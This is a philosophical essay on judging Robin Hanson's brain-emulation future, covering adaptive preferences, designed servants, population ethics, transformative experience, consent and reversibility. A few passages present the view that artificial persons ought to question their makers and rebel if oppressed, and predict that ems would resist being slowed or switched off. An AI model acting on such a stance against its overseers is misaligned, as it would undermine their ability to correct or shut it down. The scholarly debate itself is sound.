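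The argument does show that people in one era can reject the next whether or not it is worse. Their horror therefore doesn't prove that a future is bad, though the argument doesn't show that the future is fine either.

Alexander raises a different objection to the argument. He finds it infuriating when people say that their ancestors were wrong to object to racial equality and secularism, and that they therefore approve in advance of whatever values come next. He recalls a science fiction story with starships, aliens and plenty for everyone, in which rape was legal and people thought opposing it was bigoted. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it. Alexander concludes that people who say they approve of all future values are thinking only of values "slightly more progressive than ours".

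He credits Hanson with describing a future that upsets even these people. He accepts that we would horrify our traditional ancestors, and that a world of happy workaholics is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds. But he asks whether a person can call their values "provincial and arbitrary" and still defend them no matter what.

It seems reasonable to answer yes. Anyone deciding what to protect has to use some set of values, and the values of future ems are no less local than ours. But the farmer could have used the same argument to justify burning down the first factory, and ems could use it against us. Alexander's reply can justify someone in resisting a future they hate, but it gives people who don't already share their values no reason to hate it.

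### How much shock should count

Yudkowsky agrees with Hanson that people would find even a good future disturbing. In his 2009 essay *Eutopia is Scary*, he imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would also be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened". Yudkowsky thinks we should expect to feel the same about a good future. A utopia that contains nothing shocking is more likely to be a writer's attempt to reassure us than a plausible account of a better world.

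He doesn't conclude that shocking futures are good. He calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying fallacies, because most possible changes make things worse and very few discomforts come from improvement. If good and bad futures would both shock us, we can learn very little from the shock about which kind we face, just as we can learn little from a rejection if people reject nearly every detailed future.

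Yudkowsky's point therefore removes the objection that rests on shock alone, but Hanson still has to show that the em world is one of the rare good ones. Franklin's reaction would also be easier to assess if we knew what had caused it. He might be disgusted by our clothes and frightened by our nuclear weapons, and the fear would be much better justified than the disgust.

### Cohen on existing value

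Bostrom and Ord consider a preference for the present an error when it has no other justification. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that the existence of something valuable could itself justify keeping it. His *Rescuing conservatism* (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it.

Suppose a town could demolish a fine old library to build a slightly finer one in its place. If only the amount of value mattered, the town should do it. Cohen would say that people can value the old library as the particular thing it is, not only for the amount of value it contains. They can also value it because of their own history with it, as someone treasures a grandmother's ring. He adds more briefly that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything to our wishes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews'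 *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of the book that contains the essay, stresses that his bias isn't absolute, so a good enough replacement could still justify demolition.

The reversal test doesn't refute this view. A person may want the library neither larger nor smaller without thinking its current size is the best possible, because size isn't why they want to keep it. But philosophers disagree about what would justify the bias. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations and defends the one he calls "object-affecting". Personal attachment might also explain the bias entirely. Most people wouldn't swap their friends for better ones, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone should prefer existing friendships in general.

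Cohen's view gives people a reason to object if ems would destroy things that are valuable now. It applies best to human beings and to the languages, crafts and places they love, and less well to jobs. Some work is valuable in the way the library is, such as a tradition of violin making that a machine could surpass but not continue. Call centre work is much harder to defend this way, and Cohen, a socialist, is unlikely to have cherished wage labour as such.

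This reason also weakens the further away the future is. Over a century, most workplaces and neighbourhoods would change beyond recognition even without ems, so an objection based on attachment to today's has little to do with machines. An objection on behalf of humanity, or of a craft handed down over generations, holds for longer. If humans kept their wealth, as Hanson hopes, they could also keep the violin workshops, though people might not want to work in them.

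### Which objections survive

Objections about ownership and political power easily pass the reversal test. People who fear that a few owners will control the machines usually think wealth and power are already too concentrated, so they would like to move in the opposite direction rather than preserve the present. They could have made the same complaint if they had been foragers or farmers.

The wish for humans to keep deciding how things go also reflects more than attachment to the present, because most people would be glad if humanity had more control over disease, famine and war than it has now. The same is true of Alexander's fear for edited ems, since few people would object to a little more humour and friendship in the world.

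It is harder to tell whether wanting to be needed reflects attachment to the present. A retired widower who wishes that more people relied on him is not showing such attachment, because he wants his situation to change. The parent of a severely disabled child, who can never take a day off, may reasonably want people to rely on her less. Someone who wants to be needed neither more nor less can say that too little is lonely and too much is exhausting. That reason doesn't show that the present level is best, but it does explain why a world in which nobody relied on anyone could be worse than ours.

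The weakest objection is that people should have to earn their living. Unless it depends on a fear of losing power or purpose, it is hard to explain why needing to work less would be bad when needing to work more would be bad too. Strangeness alone is no better a reason to reject a future, because it would also have been a reason to reject the world we live in now. Someone might still object that the em world would replace people and traditions that deserve to last. On Cohen's view, that is a reason to reject it, but a sufficiently good future could outweigh that reason.

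## Whether the contentment of future residents settles the matter

Hanson advises readers to see em life as a typical em would. In the passage that Slate Star Codex quotes, he tells them to look at what ems enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to what ems would criticise about us. He expects most ems to be glad to be ems. This advice could also serve as a reply to anyone who rejects the em world because of the people and traditions it might replace.

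His advice suggests a stronger argument than he makes himself:

1. Most residents of the em world would endorse their lives.
2. The people who live a life are the best judges of it.
3. So outsiders who reject the em world should defer to its residents.

The conclusion also needs an unstated assumption, that a future is good whenever the lives in it are good.

### Whether ems would be glad

Hanson has some good reasons to expect contented ems. Employers would mostly copy people who love their jobs. Most ems would remember agreeing to the purpose they were copied for, and they would spend their free time in beautiful virtual places without hunger or illness.

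Caplan doubts that employers would be so gentle. He asks on Econlib why they wouldn't threaten ems with pain, hunger or sudden death, and carry out the threats often enough to make them credible. Hanson argues in his book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate people well. Caplan replies that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists couldn't quit, and Caplan thinks the fear of execution motivated them powerfully.

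The first premise depends partly on whether ems could leave a bad job. An em on a subsistence wage can't stop working for long, but it could retire by slowing down. In Slate Star Codex's example, running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, so running it at a thousandth of that speed costs 10 cents. An em with $10 in a bond that pays 1% could live on the interest indefinitely, but it would experience only about a week for every twenty years that passed. It would lose touch with almost everyone it knew, and a war could destroy its data centre after what felt like a few minutes.

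Surveys might also miss unhappy ems. Hanson suggests that ems who become depressed or lovesick might be replaced by versions saved before the trouble began. Suppose one em in ten becomes miserable each year, and its employer restores an earlier version within a day. A survey on any given day would find only about one miserable em in 3,650.

### Who can judge a life

The second premise is plausible, though limited. An em would know what a day of em work feels like, while Hanson's readers can only guess. The earliest ems would also remember being human, so they could compare the two lives, which nobody alive today can do.

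But if living a life makes someone its best judge, we are the best judges of ours. Later ems with no memory of human life would be poorly placed to criticise it, and Hanson would have no reason to give their criticisms of us more weight than our criticisms of them.

People can also know how their life feels and still misjudge it. In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) discusses a wife imagined by the philosopher Thomas Hill in 1973. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants to see, and is devoted to serving him. If she says she is content, we should believe her, but she may be a poor judge of whether she deserves more, because she has learned to treat her own wishes as unimportant.

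### Where contentment comes from

An adaptive preference is one a person forms by adjusting to limited options. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argued that we can't use the fox's opinion to justify keeping the grapes from him, since he holds it only because he can't have them. He distinguished adaptive preferences from those people form by deliberately training themselves to want less, as the Stoics recommended.

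Martha Nussbaum later applied the idea to poor women in India, in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Some of them had come to accept violence, low pay or malnutrition as a normal part of a woman's life. Nussbaum doesn't think every such adjustment is bad, since people sensibly give up hopes they could never fulfil. She identifies the harmful ones using a list of things everyone should be able to do, such as live in good health and move about without fear of assault. Her list gives outsiders a standard for questioning residents' contentment, but she wrote it for humans, and it isn't obvious how much of it would apply to minds that can't fall ill.

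People in the em world could adjust to a life they can't change, as Elster's fox does. Employers could also get contented ems by copying only people who are already willing, or by editing minds to make them content.

The strength of residents' contentment as evidence that their lives are good depends on whether they would have complained if their lives had been bad. Suppose a life is as likely to be good as bad. If the person living it would endorse a good life 90% of the time and a bad one 30% of the time, their endorsement raises the chance that the life is good from 50% to 75%. If they would endorse a good life every time and a bad one 99% of the time, their endorsement raises that chance only to just over 50%, although a complaint would show that the life was bad.

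### Four kinds of contented resident

An em might be an unedited copy of someone who already loves long hours, working in a similar job, like the copies of Alexander that Hanson thinks employers would want. If such an em enjoys its work, that is good evidence that the work suits it, because nobody has altered its tastes and it could notice if the job became miserable. But the original may have loved long hours partly because he had a family, a good salary and the freedom to stop. The em may have none of these, so we would have to ask it again after it had lived as an em for a while.

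Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, describes Cam, a real worker with modest wants who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at the University of California, Riverside, since he graduated from there in the 1980s. Cam likes playing a small part in the university's work, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel sees no lack of self-respect in this. He adds that a robot who chose a similar life should be ready to quit if conditions got worse, which an em on a subsistence wage might find difficult.

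Selection produces a different kind of contentment. Alexander worries that employers could ignore the moral objections of 99% of people by copying the 1% who accept a practice. Suppose a company asks 1,000 people whether it may copy them each morning and delete the copies at night. Ten agree, and the company makes 100 million copies of each. Without anyone changing their mind, approval has risen from 1% of the people asked to 100% of the billion copies.

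Those ten people may be right about their own lives. Some ems might feel that ending a copy is like handing a task back to another version of themselves, and if they say that they enjoyed the day and don't fear being deleted at the end of it, we have little reason to doubt them. But their approval is almost no evidence that deletion is harmless, because the company chose them for believing that it is. Even if deletion were as bad as death, the company could have found ten people who believed otherwise just as easily. Deleted copies also can't report whether deletion harmed them.

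The most disturbing worker Alexander describes is an em whose employer controls its reward centre, the part of the brain that produces pleasure and motivation. The employer could make any task feel satisfying, so the em would praise a terrible job as warmly as a good one, and its endorsement would be no evidence that the job is good. Alexander thinks this condition is far more abject than that of a slave, who can at least hate being enslaved.

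Hanson expects little slavery among ems, because they would probably have a strong rule of law, free workers produce more, and an owner would save little when free ems already work for subsistence wages. These reasons don't rule out employers controlling an em's reward centre. An em could agree to this in a contract, and employers could then copy the ems who agreed. This control might let an employer withhold pleasure from an em who disobeyed, which would make the threats Caplan describes easy to carry out.

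If ems feel anything, the pleasure might be real, and someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could call this a good life. But their reason would be the pleasure, and the em's praise for its job would not give them another one.

In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), the state breeds and trains people for their place in society. Bales recalls that the state shows flowers to babies of the Delta caste and then gives them electric shocks, because people who love nature don't keep factories busy. Alexander points out that this society, like Hanson's, has little crime, enough food and full employment, and that dystopian novels are meant to remind us that we value other things besides material security.

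When an adult Delta says he doesn't miss the countryside, we learn only that the shocks worked. He is much more reliable about whether his dinner was good or his back hurts, because nobody trained him to get those wrong. So even in this society, outsiders should take residents seriously on some subjects and be most sceptical on those where the state deliberately shaped their views.

### Making people who want to serve

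Philosophers have discussed installed contentment mostly by imagining artificial servants. In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends creating them. He imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that builds people from metal or living cells and gives them whatever basic desires the user selects. One button makes a person who enjoys clean, folded laundry as much as we enjoy a fine meal.

Petersen begins with easier cases, arguing that it is hard to say what is wrong with using the machine to make an ordinary child, or a child who dislikes tobacco and loves mathematics. Evolution might produce people like that in millions of years, and we wouldn't think them less free than ourselves. An exact duplicate made by the machine should then be just as free. If a built-in love of mathematics doesn't take away someone's freedom, he sees no reason why an equally strong love of laundry should. He would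 let the launderers stop if they ever reasoned their way out of wanting to do laundry.

He also asks whether pressing the button could wrong anyone. The launderer had no earlier desires for the machine to overwrite. If someone had pressed the button for a sculptor instead, the launderer would never have existed, so we can't say the launderer lost the chance to be a sculptor.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Schwitzgebel and Garza object with an example from the novelist Douglas Adams. An intelligent cow introduces itself to diners as the dish of the day and is offended when one of them orders a salad. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the cow fails to see that its life matters more than a meal, and they blame its makers for leaving it without self-respect.

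Schwitzgebel and Garza also think the history of a desire matters. They imagine "Sun Probe", a conscious spacecraft whose first act on waking is to fly joyfully into the Sun to gather data. They compare it with "Second Probe", which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of life, and eventually chooses the same mission for the same reasons. They think Second Probe's choice is more its own. They propose that anyone who makes a mind capable of reflecting on its values should give it time to explore and perhaps change them.

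Even if two probes with the same thoughts at launch must be equally free, as Petersen could reply, their histories clearly affect what we can learn from their contentment, because Second Probe had years in which to discover that it wanted something else. The em copied unchanged from an adult is more like Second Probe, since its memories include real experience of other possibilities, while the worker with a controlled reward centre is more like Sun Probe.

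Bales objects that a willing servant lacks autonomy, meaning roughly that it doesn't govern itself. In a story he borrows from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises Beth, who is thriving without working very hard, to make her as industrious as her colleague Ann. The two now want much the same things, but only Ann seems to govern herself. Petersen can answer that the dean overwrote Beth's earlier desires, whereas the launderer had no earlier desires to overwrite.

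So Bales also gives reasons that don't require an earlier self. A servant made only to please wants to vacuum because someone else wants a clean room, and all its other wants also depend on other people's wishes. It also can't give up its desire to serve, because it has no other desires that could lead it to change. This is a serious objection to making minds that care only about serving, but it applies much less to most of Hanson's ems, who would have friends, lovers and ambitions of their own.

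In a 2025 paper, Schwitzgebel discusses Klara, the artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's 2021 novel *Klara and the Sun*, who ends her life in a junkyard, contentedly remembering the girl she served. He calls creating her an "ethical atrocity", even though she is happy, because her makers left her unable to value herself as an equal. He thinks any artificial person should be inclined to question its makers' values and to rebel if they oppress it. In *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?*, Bartek Chomanski also opposes making obedient servants with human-level intelligence. According to Schwitzgebel, Chomanski objects that their makers would be manipulative, a fault that the servants' happiness wouldn't remove.

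Schwitzgebel admits that classical utilitarians, who care only about the balance of pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree. He argues that it would be odd to respect the worth of every person except oneself. That seems right, but it shows only that Klara is mistaken about her own worth. People who underrate themselves can still have good lives, so he also needs to claim that self-respect is very valuable in itself, and he relies mostly on intuition to support that claim.

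Petersen admits that his own view sometimes feels "ethically fishy" to him. He gives the feeling little weight because people's gut reactions to those unlike themselves have a poor record. Bales replies that instinctive sympathy has also driven many moral improvements. Hanson's audiences may have had both kinds of reaction, some recoiling from ems because they are strange and others feeling sorry for them.

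### What contentment cannot answer

Hanson allows for standards other than the residents' own view. In the *Choices* chapter of his book, he writes that whether the em era would be good depends on the criteria we use, and that some people care mainly about the very distant future. By their standard, a contented era that led to disaster would be bad.

The contentment of future residents also doesn't determine who should exist. Suppose the same resources could support either a trillion contented ems or ten billion contented humans. Either population would be glad to exist, so their gladness can't settle which we should prefer. Counting contented residents would favour the ems simply because there are more of them. It would also reward anyone who filled the world with minds that needed few resources and were easy to please.

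Petersen accepts that it might be wrong to make a launderer instead of a sculptor if the sculptor would have a better life, even though nobody is harmed. He sees nothing wrong with making both. But in a crowded em economy, the two would compete for the same hardware, so there may not be room for both.

A person can also be glad to exist when it was wrong to create them. Schwitzgebel imagines parents who have a child only on the understanding that they will give it a happy life until the age of nine, then kill it painlessly to save money. The child might prefer that life to none, but the parents would be acting terribly. Hanson's short-lived copies differ because they remember agreeing to the arrangement and another version of them lives on. Whether these differences make deletion acceptable depends on what people lose when a copy ends, and we can't learn that from the copies' gratitude.

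Hanson expects ems to be more grateful than we are to exist, but their gratitude wouldn't reduce what their makers owe them. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that if artificial beings owe us their existence, we probably have duties to them beyond those we have to other people.

The contentment of ems also can't show that the change treated people alive now fairly. If a landlord evicts forty families and builds new flats, the new tenants can tell us whether the flats are comfortable, but not whether the landlord broke the old tenants' leases or paid them enough to move. Likewise, a trillion happy ems couldn't show that it was right to take people's savings, or to force through a change that most people had voted against.

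## How to judge a future that ordinary wants do not reach

If the residents of a future can't settle whether it is good, people outside it need their own standards. Most people start by considering how an outcome would affect them, the people they know and the ways of life they know. This works well for judging a proposed bypass. A woman who lives beside the route knows how much she hates traffic, how long her father takes to drive to hospital, and which village shops would lose customers.

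She can use almost none of this to judge an em world a century from now. She will be dead, so it can't make her better or worse off. The residents will be copies of people she never met. Much of what could go well or badly for them has no counterpart in her life, so she has never had to decide how good or bad it would be. For example, according to the website for *The Age of Em*, most ems would fear "mind-theft", in which someone steals a mind and may torture or enslave it. They would also sometimes agree to enter simulations that they couldn't tell from reality at the time.

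Ending a short-lived copy is just as hard to judge. In *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson compares it to a party you know you won't remember. The copy could think it is about to die, or only that it won't remember what it did. He expects ems to take the second view because it helps them get along. That may explain what ems would believe, but it doesn't help an outsider decide whether they would be right.

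People's ordinary reasons for caring about a future weaken gradually the further away it is. If ems arrived in twenty years, the woman might be one of Hanson's retired humans, with every ordinary reason to worry about her savings. Concern for her grandchildren gives her a reason to care about the few decades after that, but beyond those she has to judge a world that contains nobody she loves.

### Hanson's criteria

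In *Choices*, Hanson asks whether we should want the em world to replace ours, and what small changes might improve it. Some people hardly care about anything beyond the near future, so how the em era turns out hardly matters to them. The book does not cover the concerns of people who care mainly about the very distant future. For people who care about the era itself, one simple option he gives is to judge it by how warm and moral its people would be, which is the standard Bain and colleagues found people using for future societies.

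Ems might do fairly well by that standard. The book's website describes them as more agreeable and conscientious than people today, because such workers are more productive. Most would also have experienced at least fifty years of life, and Hanson expects older minds to lie less, commit fewer crimes and trust each other more. But ems would also flatter their bosses more and discriminate against people with few copies. Someone who cares only about warmth could still approve of a world that appalls Hanson's audiences. I doubt this would change many of their minds, because kind and honest people can have miserable lives.

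Hanson used a different standard when Caplan asked him to score several futures. In his reply, which Caplan printed on Econlib (2016), he took the score to mean "an integral over the value of the entire future", or the total value over all of time. He found it hard to interpret "hell", the bottom of the scale, without knowing how many people would suffer and for how long. He also wrote that his values shouldn't affect anyone's view of the book, because he presents himself in it as an expert on facts.

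Hanson's values may show in the book anyway. A review on Bayesian Investor discusses a paragraph about whether ems deserve charity more than people living today. The reviewer doubts that ems could deserve it because of poverty, since most would be comfortable. But Hanson might be hinting that a donation could create many more happy ems, which simple utilitarianism could rank above helping today's poor.

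### Totals and averages

Criteria like these are impersonal, meaning that they rank outcomes without asking who is in them or how they are related to the judge. They seem well suited to a future full of strangers, but they can disagree completely. Suppose that we could measure welfare, and that two possible worlds looked like this:

| | Human world | Em world |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 8 billion | 1 trillion |
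| Welfare per person | 10 | 1 |
| Total welfare | 80 billion | 1 trillion |

The em world has 12.5 times as much total welfare, while the human world has ten times as much welfare per person. Two people could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about which world is better.

The British philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that if we judge populations by their total wellbeing, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one, however good the lives in the smaller one are. He called this the "repugnant conclusion". *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* connects it to Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that gains so much from everyone else's sacrifices that utilitarians seem obliged to sacrifice everyone to it. Parfit found it hard to imagine one life worth millions of times as much as the best human life. Millions of extra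 lives are easy to imagine, and cheap copying of digital minds could create them.

Judging by average welfare avoids this problem but gives other strange results. If humans survive at first, as Hanson expects, and both populations share one world, average welfare falls from 10 to about 1.07, even though no human has lost anything and every em is glad to exist. By the same measure, a world with only one person, whose welfare is 11, would be better than either world.

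Some philosophers compromise by counting only welfare above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the human world scores 72.8 billion and the em world 100 billion. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reverses the ranking, with 72.4 billion for the human world and 50 billion for the em world. The ranking therefore depends on a difference of 0.05 in welfare, which nobody knows how to measure in an em.

Differences in speed also complicate the comparison. If the figures in the table are for each year of experience, an em running at 1,000 times human speed gets 1,000 units of welfare in a calendar year, while a human gets 10. Per calendar year, the em world then has higher average welfare too, by 100 to 1. Nobody has had to choose between calendar time and experienced time before, because all humans live at about the same speed.

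### Experiences that change the judge

Better formulas may not help if people can't know what to put into them. The philosopher L. A. Paul raises this problem for what she calls transformative experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, these change your core preferences and teach you what something is like, which you couldn't have learned any other way. Paul's main example is having a first child, and a more fanciful one is becoming a vampire.

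In standard decision theory, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Paul argues that you can't assign a value to life as a vampire, because you don't know what it is like and the vampire may want different things from you. Bykvist (2015), in *Transformative Experience*, describes Paul's conclusion that you can choose such a life rationally only if you value discovering what it is like, whether it turns out to be good or bad.

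Waking up as an em would probably be transformative in this sense. Blackford (2021) argues in *Destiny and Desire* that whole societies face a similar problem, because a policy can change the standards by which citizens later judge it. They may then welcome consequences they would have voted against beforehand.

The main objection is that you can know something is good without knowing what it is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, in which everyone who looks inside a mystery box enjoys the experience but nobody can describe it. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that people who rely on others' reports are not choosing authentically, because they are not using values they assigned themselves.

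That reply is somewhat persuasive for a couple deciding whether to have a child, but much less so for a public decision. A health minister can decide to pay for sewers without knowing what cholera feels like. Similarly, the value of discovery might justify one curious volunteer in becoming an em, but it would be a poor reason to retire eight billion other people.

The mystery box comparison doesn't remove the problem entirely, because nobody has yet experienced a radical change to human beings. Blackford thinks this sets such changes apart from parenthood or medical school. A student can watch doctors at work and get an imperfect idea of what becoming one involves, but the first person to change radically has no such examples and is more like a traveller setting out with no particular destination.

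Changing preferences would still be a problem even if we knew what em life was like. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests combining the values of a person's past, present and future selves, giving each a weight. Paul objects that this treats your future self like another person. Hanson's ems would be other people to most of us, so the objection matters less here, but somebody still has to set the weights. Suppose people today rate the em world at −5 and its residents rate it at 6. The combined rating is positive if residents get more than about 45% of the weight. If everyone counts equally, a trillion residents get over 99% of the weight, and the ratings of eight billion humans hardly affect the result.

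Giving residents equal weight would therefore reward mass copying, just as counting contented residents would, but giving them no weight would let us ignore people who might suffer terribly. In *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, Sebo and Paul (2019) raise a related question for people trying to do good, which is whether a rational decision should rest only on the preferences someone has before making it.

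### Roden on judging in advance

David Roden, a philosopher at the Open University, thinks we can't evaluate posthumans until they exist. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) describes a "posthuman impasse" in which we have a duty to consider what our technology might produce, but the most important results might be too alien for us to assess.

Roden takes an example from Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which software agents trade too fast for any conscious being to keep up, and convert inhabited planets to more "productive" uses. This world is much like Alexander's Ascended Economy. Roden points out that a novelist can decide that such a world is dreadful. Real posthumans might differ from us as much as we differ from other primates, and we might be unable to judge their lives fairly.

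Roden defines posthumans by their independence. Humans, languages, cities and machines depend on one another, and he calls this network the "Wide Human". A descendant of the network becomes posthuman when technical changes allow it to function and reproduce outside the network, and its own descendants are posthuman too. Roden leaves intelligence and feelings out of the definition because he doesn't think we can predict what such beings would be like. He thinks we can find out only by letting the process run. He concludes that since we have an interest in assessing posthumans, we also have an interest in creating or becoming them.

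Early ems probably wouldn't qualify, since they would work in the human economy and remember human lives, but a later em society that had split off completely might. Roden's argument therefore casts more doubt on confident opinions about the distant descendants of ems than on opinions about the first em offices.

The main objection is that the experiment could go terribly wrong. Under the precautionary principle, people who want to create posthumans should first show that it won't cause a disaster. Roden answers that a rule against every uncertain technology would forbid almost everything, including giving up technology. A milder rule would require some evidence of danger before banning a technology, but he thinks that evidence won't exist until the technology is nearly ready. Nineteenth-century forecasters, for instance, couldn't have predicted the computer's impact from the work of logicians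 such as Boole and Frege. *Posthuman Life*, a review of Roden's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, concludes that we would most likely identify dangerous technologies too late.

Even if Roden is right about prediction, it doesn't follow that we should go ahead. A walker has an interest in knowing whether a mushroom is poisonous, but few people would recommend eating it to find out. We can also judge some of what posthumans might do without understanding them. If they killed everyone alive, that would be terrible for the victims whatever the killers were thinking.

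### Agar on human values

The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a reason to reject some futures even if we don't fully understand them. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he defends "species-relativism", the view that members of one species can properly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. He opposes "radical enhancement", which would raise human abilities far beyond those of Albert Einstein or the sprinter Usain Bolt.

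Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) reconstructs his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Humans should pursue what promotes or honours their values, and avoid what might not.
2. Ways of living that one species properly values may lack value for another.
3. Radical enhancement may create beings who don't belong to the human species.
4. So it may create beings whose ways of living lack value for humans, and humans should not pursue it.

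Agar argues that chess would lose its point if every player had the same superhuman ability built in. An enhanced player might not care, but people who love chess can still properly object to losing it. Similarly, someone could accept that em life suits ems and still think it would be a loss for humans to live that way. This objection applies to turning humans into ems, but it is much weaker against creating ems while leaving humans alone.

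The main objection to Agar is that he puts too much weight on the boundary between species. Philosophical Disquisitions says he needs to show that becoming posthuman would cross a morally significant line. Blackford doubts that humans share enough values to support Agar's argument. People in nearly all societies value survival and love their children, but they disagree about much else, and many dislike the limits of human life. Human values might therefore favour some of the changes Agar opposes.

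Ems make this problem worse. Agar defines a species as a population whose members can breed with one another, and ems reproduce by copying, so the definition barely applies to them. But an em newly copied from a violin maker would care about violins just as she does, and she might have much less in common with a human who lived 10,000 years ago. If shared values are what matter, species is the wrong place to draw the line.

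*Truly Human Enhancement*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds a historical objection. Computers have extended human intellectual abilities far beyond anything possible in the eighteenth century. Could someone in that century who foresaw them justifiably have condemned them on Agar's grounds? Agar could answer that a computer on a desk leaves its owner human, but that reply is less useful for someone whose mind runs on a computer.

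Blackford suggests that Agar would do better to appeal to values that he and his readers share. He argues that we have no choice but to judge by our current values, though these usually include some openness to changing them. I think this is the most useful answer to all three philosophers. Our judgement of the em world will be partial and uncertain, but someone who values friendship can still object to a world without it.

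### What a gut rejection is worth

Many of Hanson's listeners recoil from the em world without using any explicit criterion. As with any detailed future, their reaction tells us little about whether it is bad if they would recoil from a good one almost as often.

Suppose people reject 90% of bad strange futures and 80% of good ones. If a strange future has a 50% chance of being bad, learning that people reject it raises that chance to only about 53%.

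Acceptance would be better evidence, because it is rarer. People accept 10% of the bad futures and 20% of the good ones, so acceptance lowers the chance that a future is bad to about 33%.

More people rejecting a future doesn't necessarily mean more evidence against it. If twenty people rejected the same future for completely independent reasons, the chance that it is bad would rise to about 91%. But if they all rejected it because they had seen the same films about robots, the twentieth rejection would add almost nothing to the first. This is a reason to be careful about treating Hanson's forty years of unhappy audiences as independent evidence.

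A rejection is more informative if it lasts. Hanson advises people to learn a lot about a strange world before working to change it. Suppose that people do so for a month. Of those who first rejected a bad future, 80% still reject it, while only 30% of those who first rejected a good one do. The results would then be:

| Reaction | If the future is bad | If the future is good | Chance that it is bad |
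|---|---|---|---|
| Accept at first | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| Reject at first | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Reject at first and after a month | 72% | 24% | 75% |

These numbers are invented, and the last row depends on details helping people tell good futures from bad ones, which they may not do. Some prejudices survive years of familiarity, and people can get used to things they were right to hate. A listener who stops objecting after a month may have realised that em life is pleasant, or may just have grown tired of being angry.

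An experiment should also vary the features of a future separately, to test whether people are reacting to particular ones. If people rate the same future with and without secure property, a general dislike of strangeness should lower both ratings, so the difference between them is better evidence than either rating alone.

On Econlib, one of Caplan's readers asked how terrible it would be, from 1 to 10, to wake up tomorrow and find that everyone is in a computer, with their minds unchanged and robot bodies available at negligible cost. This scenario leaves out deleted copies, poverty and the loss of anyone you know. Someone who finds it nearly as bad as Hanson's world is probably objecting to minds in machines. If they reject Hanson's forecast but don't mind this scenario, they must be objecting to something else in the forecast, and can try to say what.

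### Consent

People can also object that they never agreed to a change, however good the resulting world would be, just as the evicted families could complain about their landlord even if the new flats were comfortable.

In Hanson's scenario, a few people could start the change for everyone. According to the book's website, wages would fall close to the cost of hardware once 1,000 people had been scanned to make ems that compete for jobs and technicians had found 1,000 useful ways to adjust the ems' minds. Those 1,000 people, about one in eight million of those alive, could consent to their own scanning but not, on everyone else's behalf, to the end of human wages.

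Requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict, because one objector could block any invention, and hardly any past change in technology would have passed. A vote after a long public argument, with compensation for the people who lose most, would be more realistic. But a majority could vote to take a minority's savings, so some protections shouldn't depend on the vote. And people who aren't yet born can't consent to any future, including one in which nothing changes.

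### Reversibility and open options

If we don't know whether a change is good, it is worth a lot to be able to undo it. Suppose that the em world is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and that staying as we are is worth 0. Going straight there has an expected value of 0. A limited trial costs 1 but tells us which world we are getting. If it is the bad one, we can go back with probability *r*. The expected value of the trial is then

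0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (1 − r) × (−10) − 1 = 5r − 1

If going back is certain, the trial is worth 4. If there is only a 10% chance of going back, it is worth −0.5, and we should stay where we are. The trial beats staying only if *r*, the chance of going back, is above 20%.

Blackford recommends something like this for human enhancement. He is more sympathetic to radical change than Agar, but he wants to reach it through moderate steps, with regular reviews and decision points. This also answers part of Roden's challenge, because people could learn from each step without committing to the final one.

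Hanson's scenario leaves very little time for reviews. A government that checked on the em economy every three months would find that typical ems had lived through 250 years since the last check. Going back would also become harder to justify. Stopping before any ems exist would kill nobody, but switching off a trillion of them might be the worst crime in history. Officials could slow them down or store them instead, but the ems would have good reason to resist. So people would have to make any real decision early, when they know least about what they are choosing.

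A commenter on Econlib wondered whether even human extinction would be permanent. Scanning a brain seems much harder than making synthetic sperm and egg cells, so ems ought to be able to bring humans back whenever they liked. That might restore the species, but not the people who had died. The decision to bring humans back would also belong to ems, not to humans.

Wanting to keep options open isn't always a reason to delay. Hanson gave a low score to a future in which humans never build AI and eventually die out, and that future also closes off many possibilities. A lasting ban could close them off sooner. The book's website notes that global limits on copying ems would need strong surveillance, and a government with that much surveillance could be very hard to remove. People who want delay should therefore prefer a ban that expires unless voters renew it.

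In 1929 the scientist J. D. Bernal imagined another way to keep both options. As Blackford recounts, he thought humanity might split, with one part perfecting human life and the other "groping unsteadily beyond it". Nobody would have to decide which life was better for everyone, and anyone who disliked the new life could keep the old one. But the two groups would still share a planet, at least at first. Blackford warns that cooperation could break down if humans and posthumans no longer felt spontaneous empathy for each other, and the humans would probably be the weaker side.
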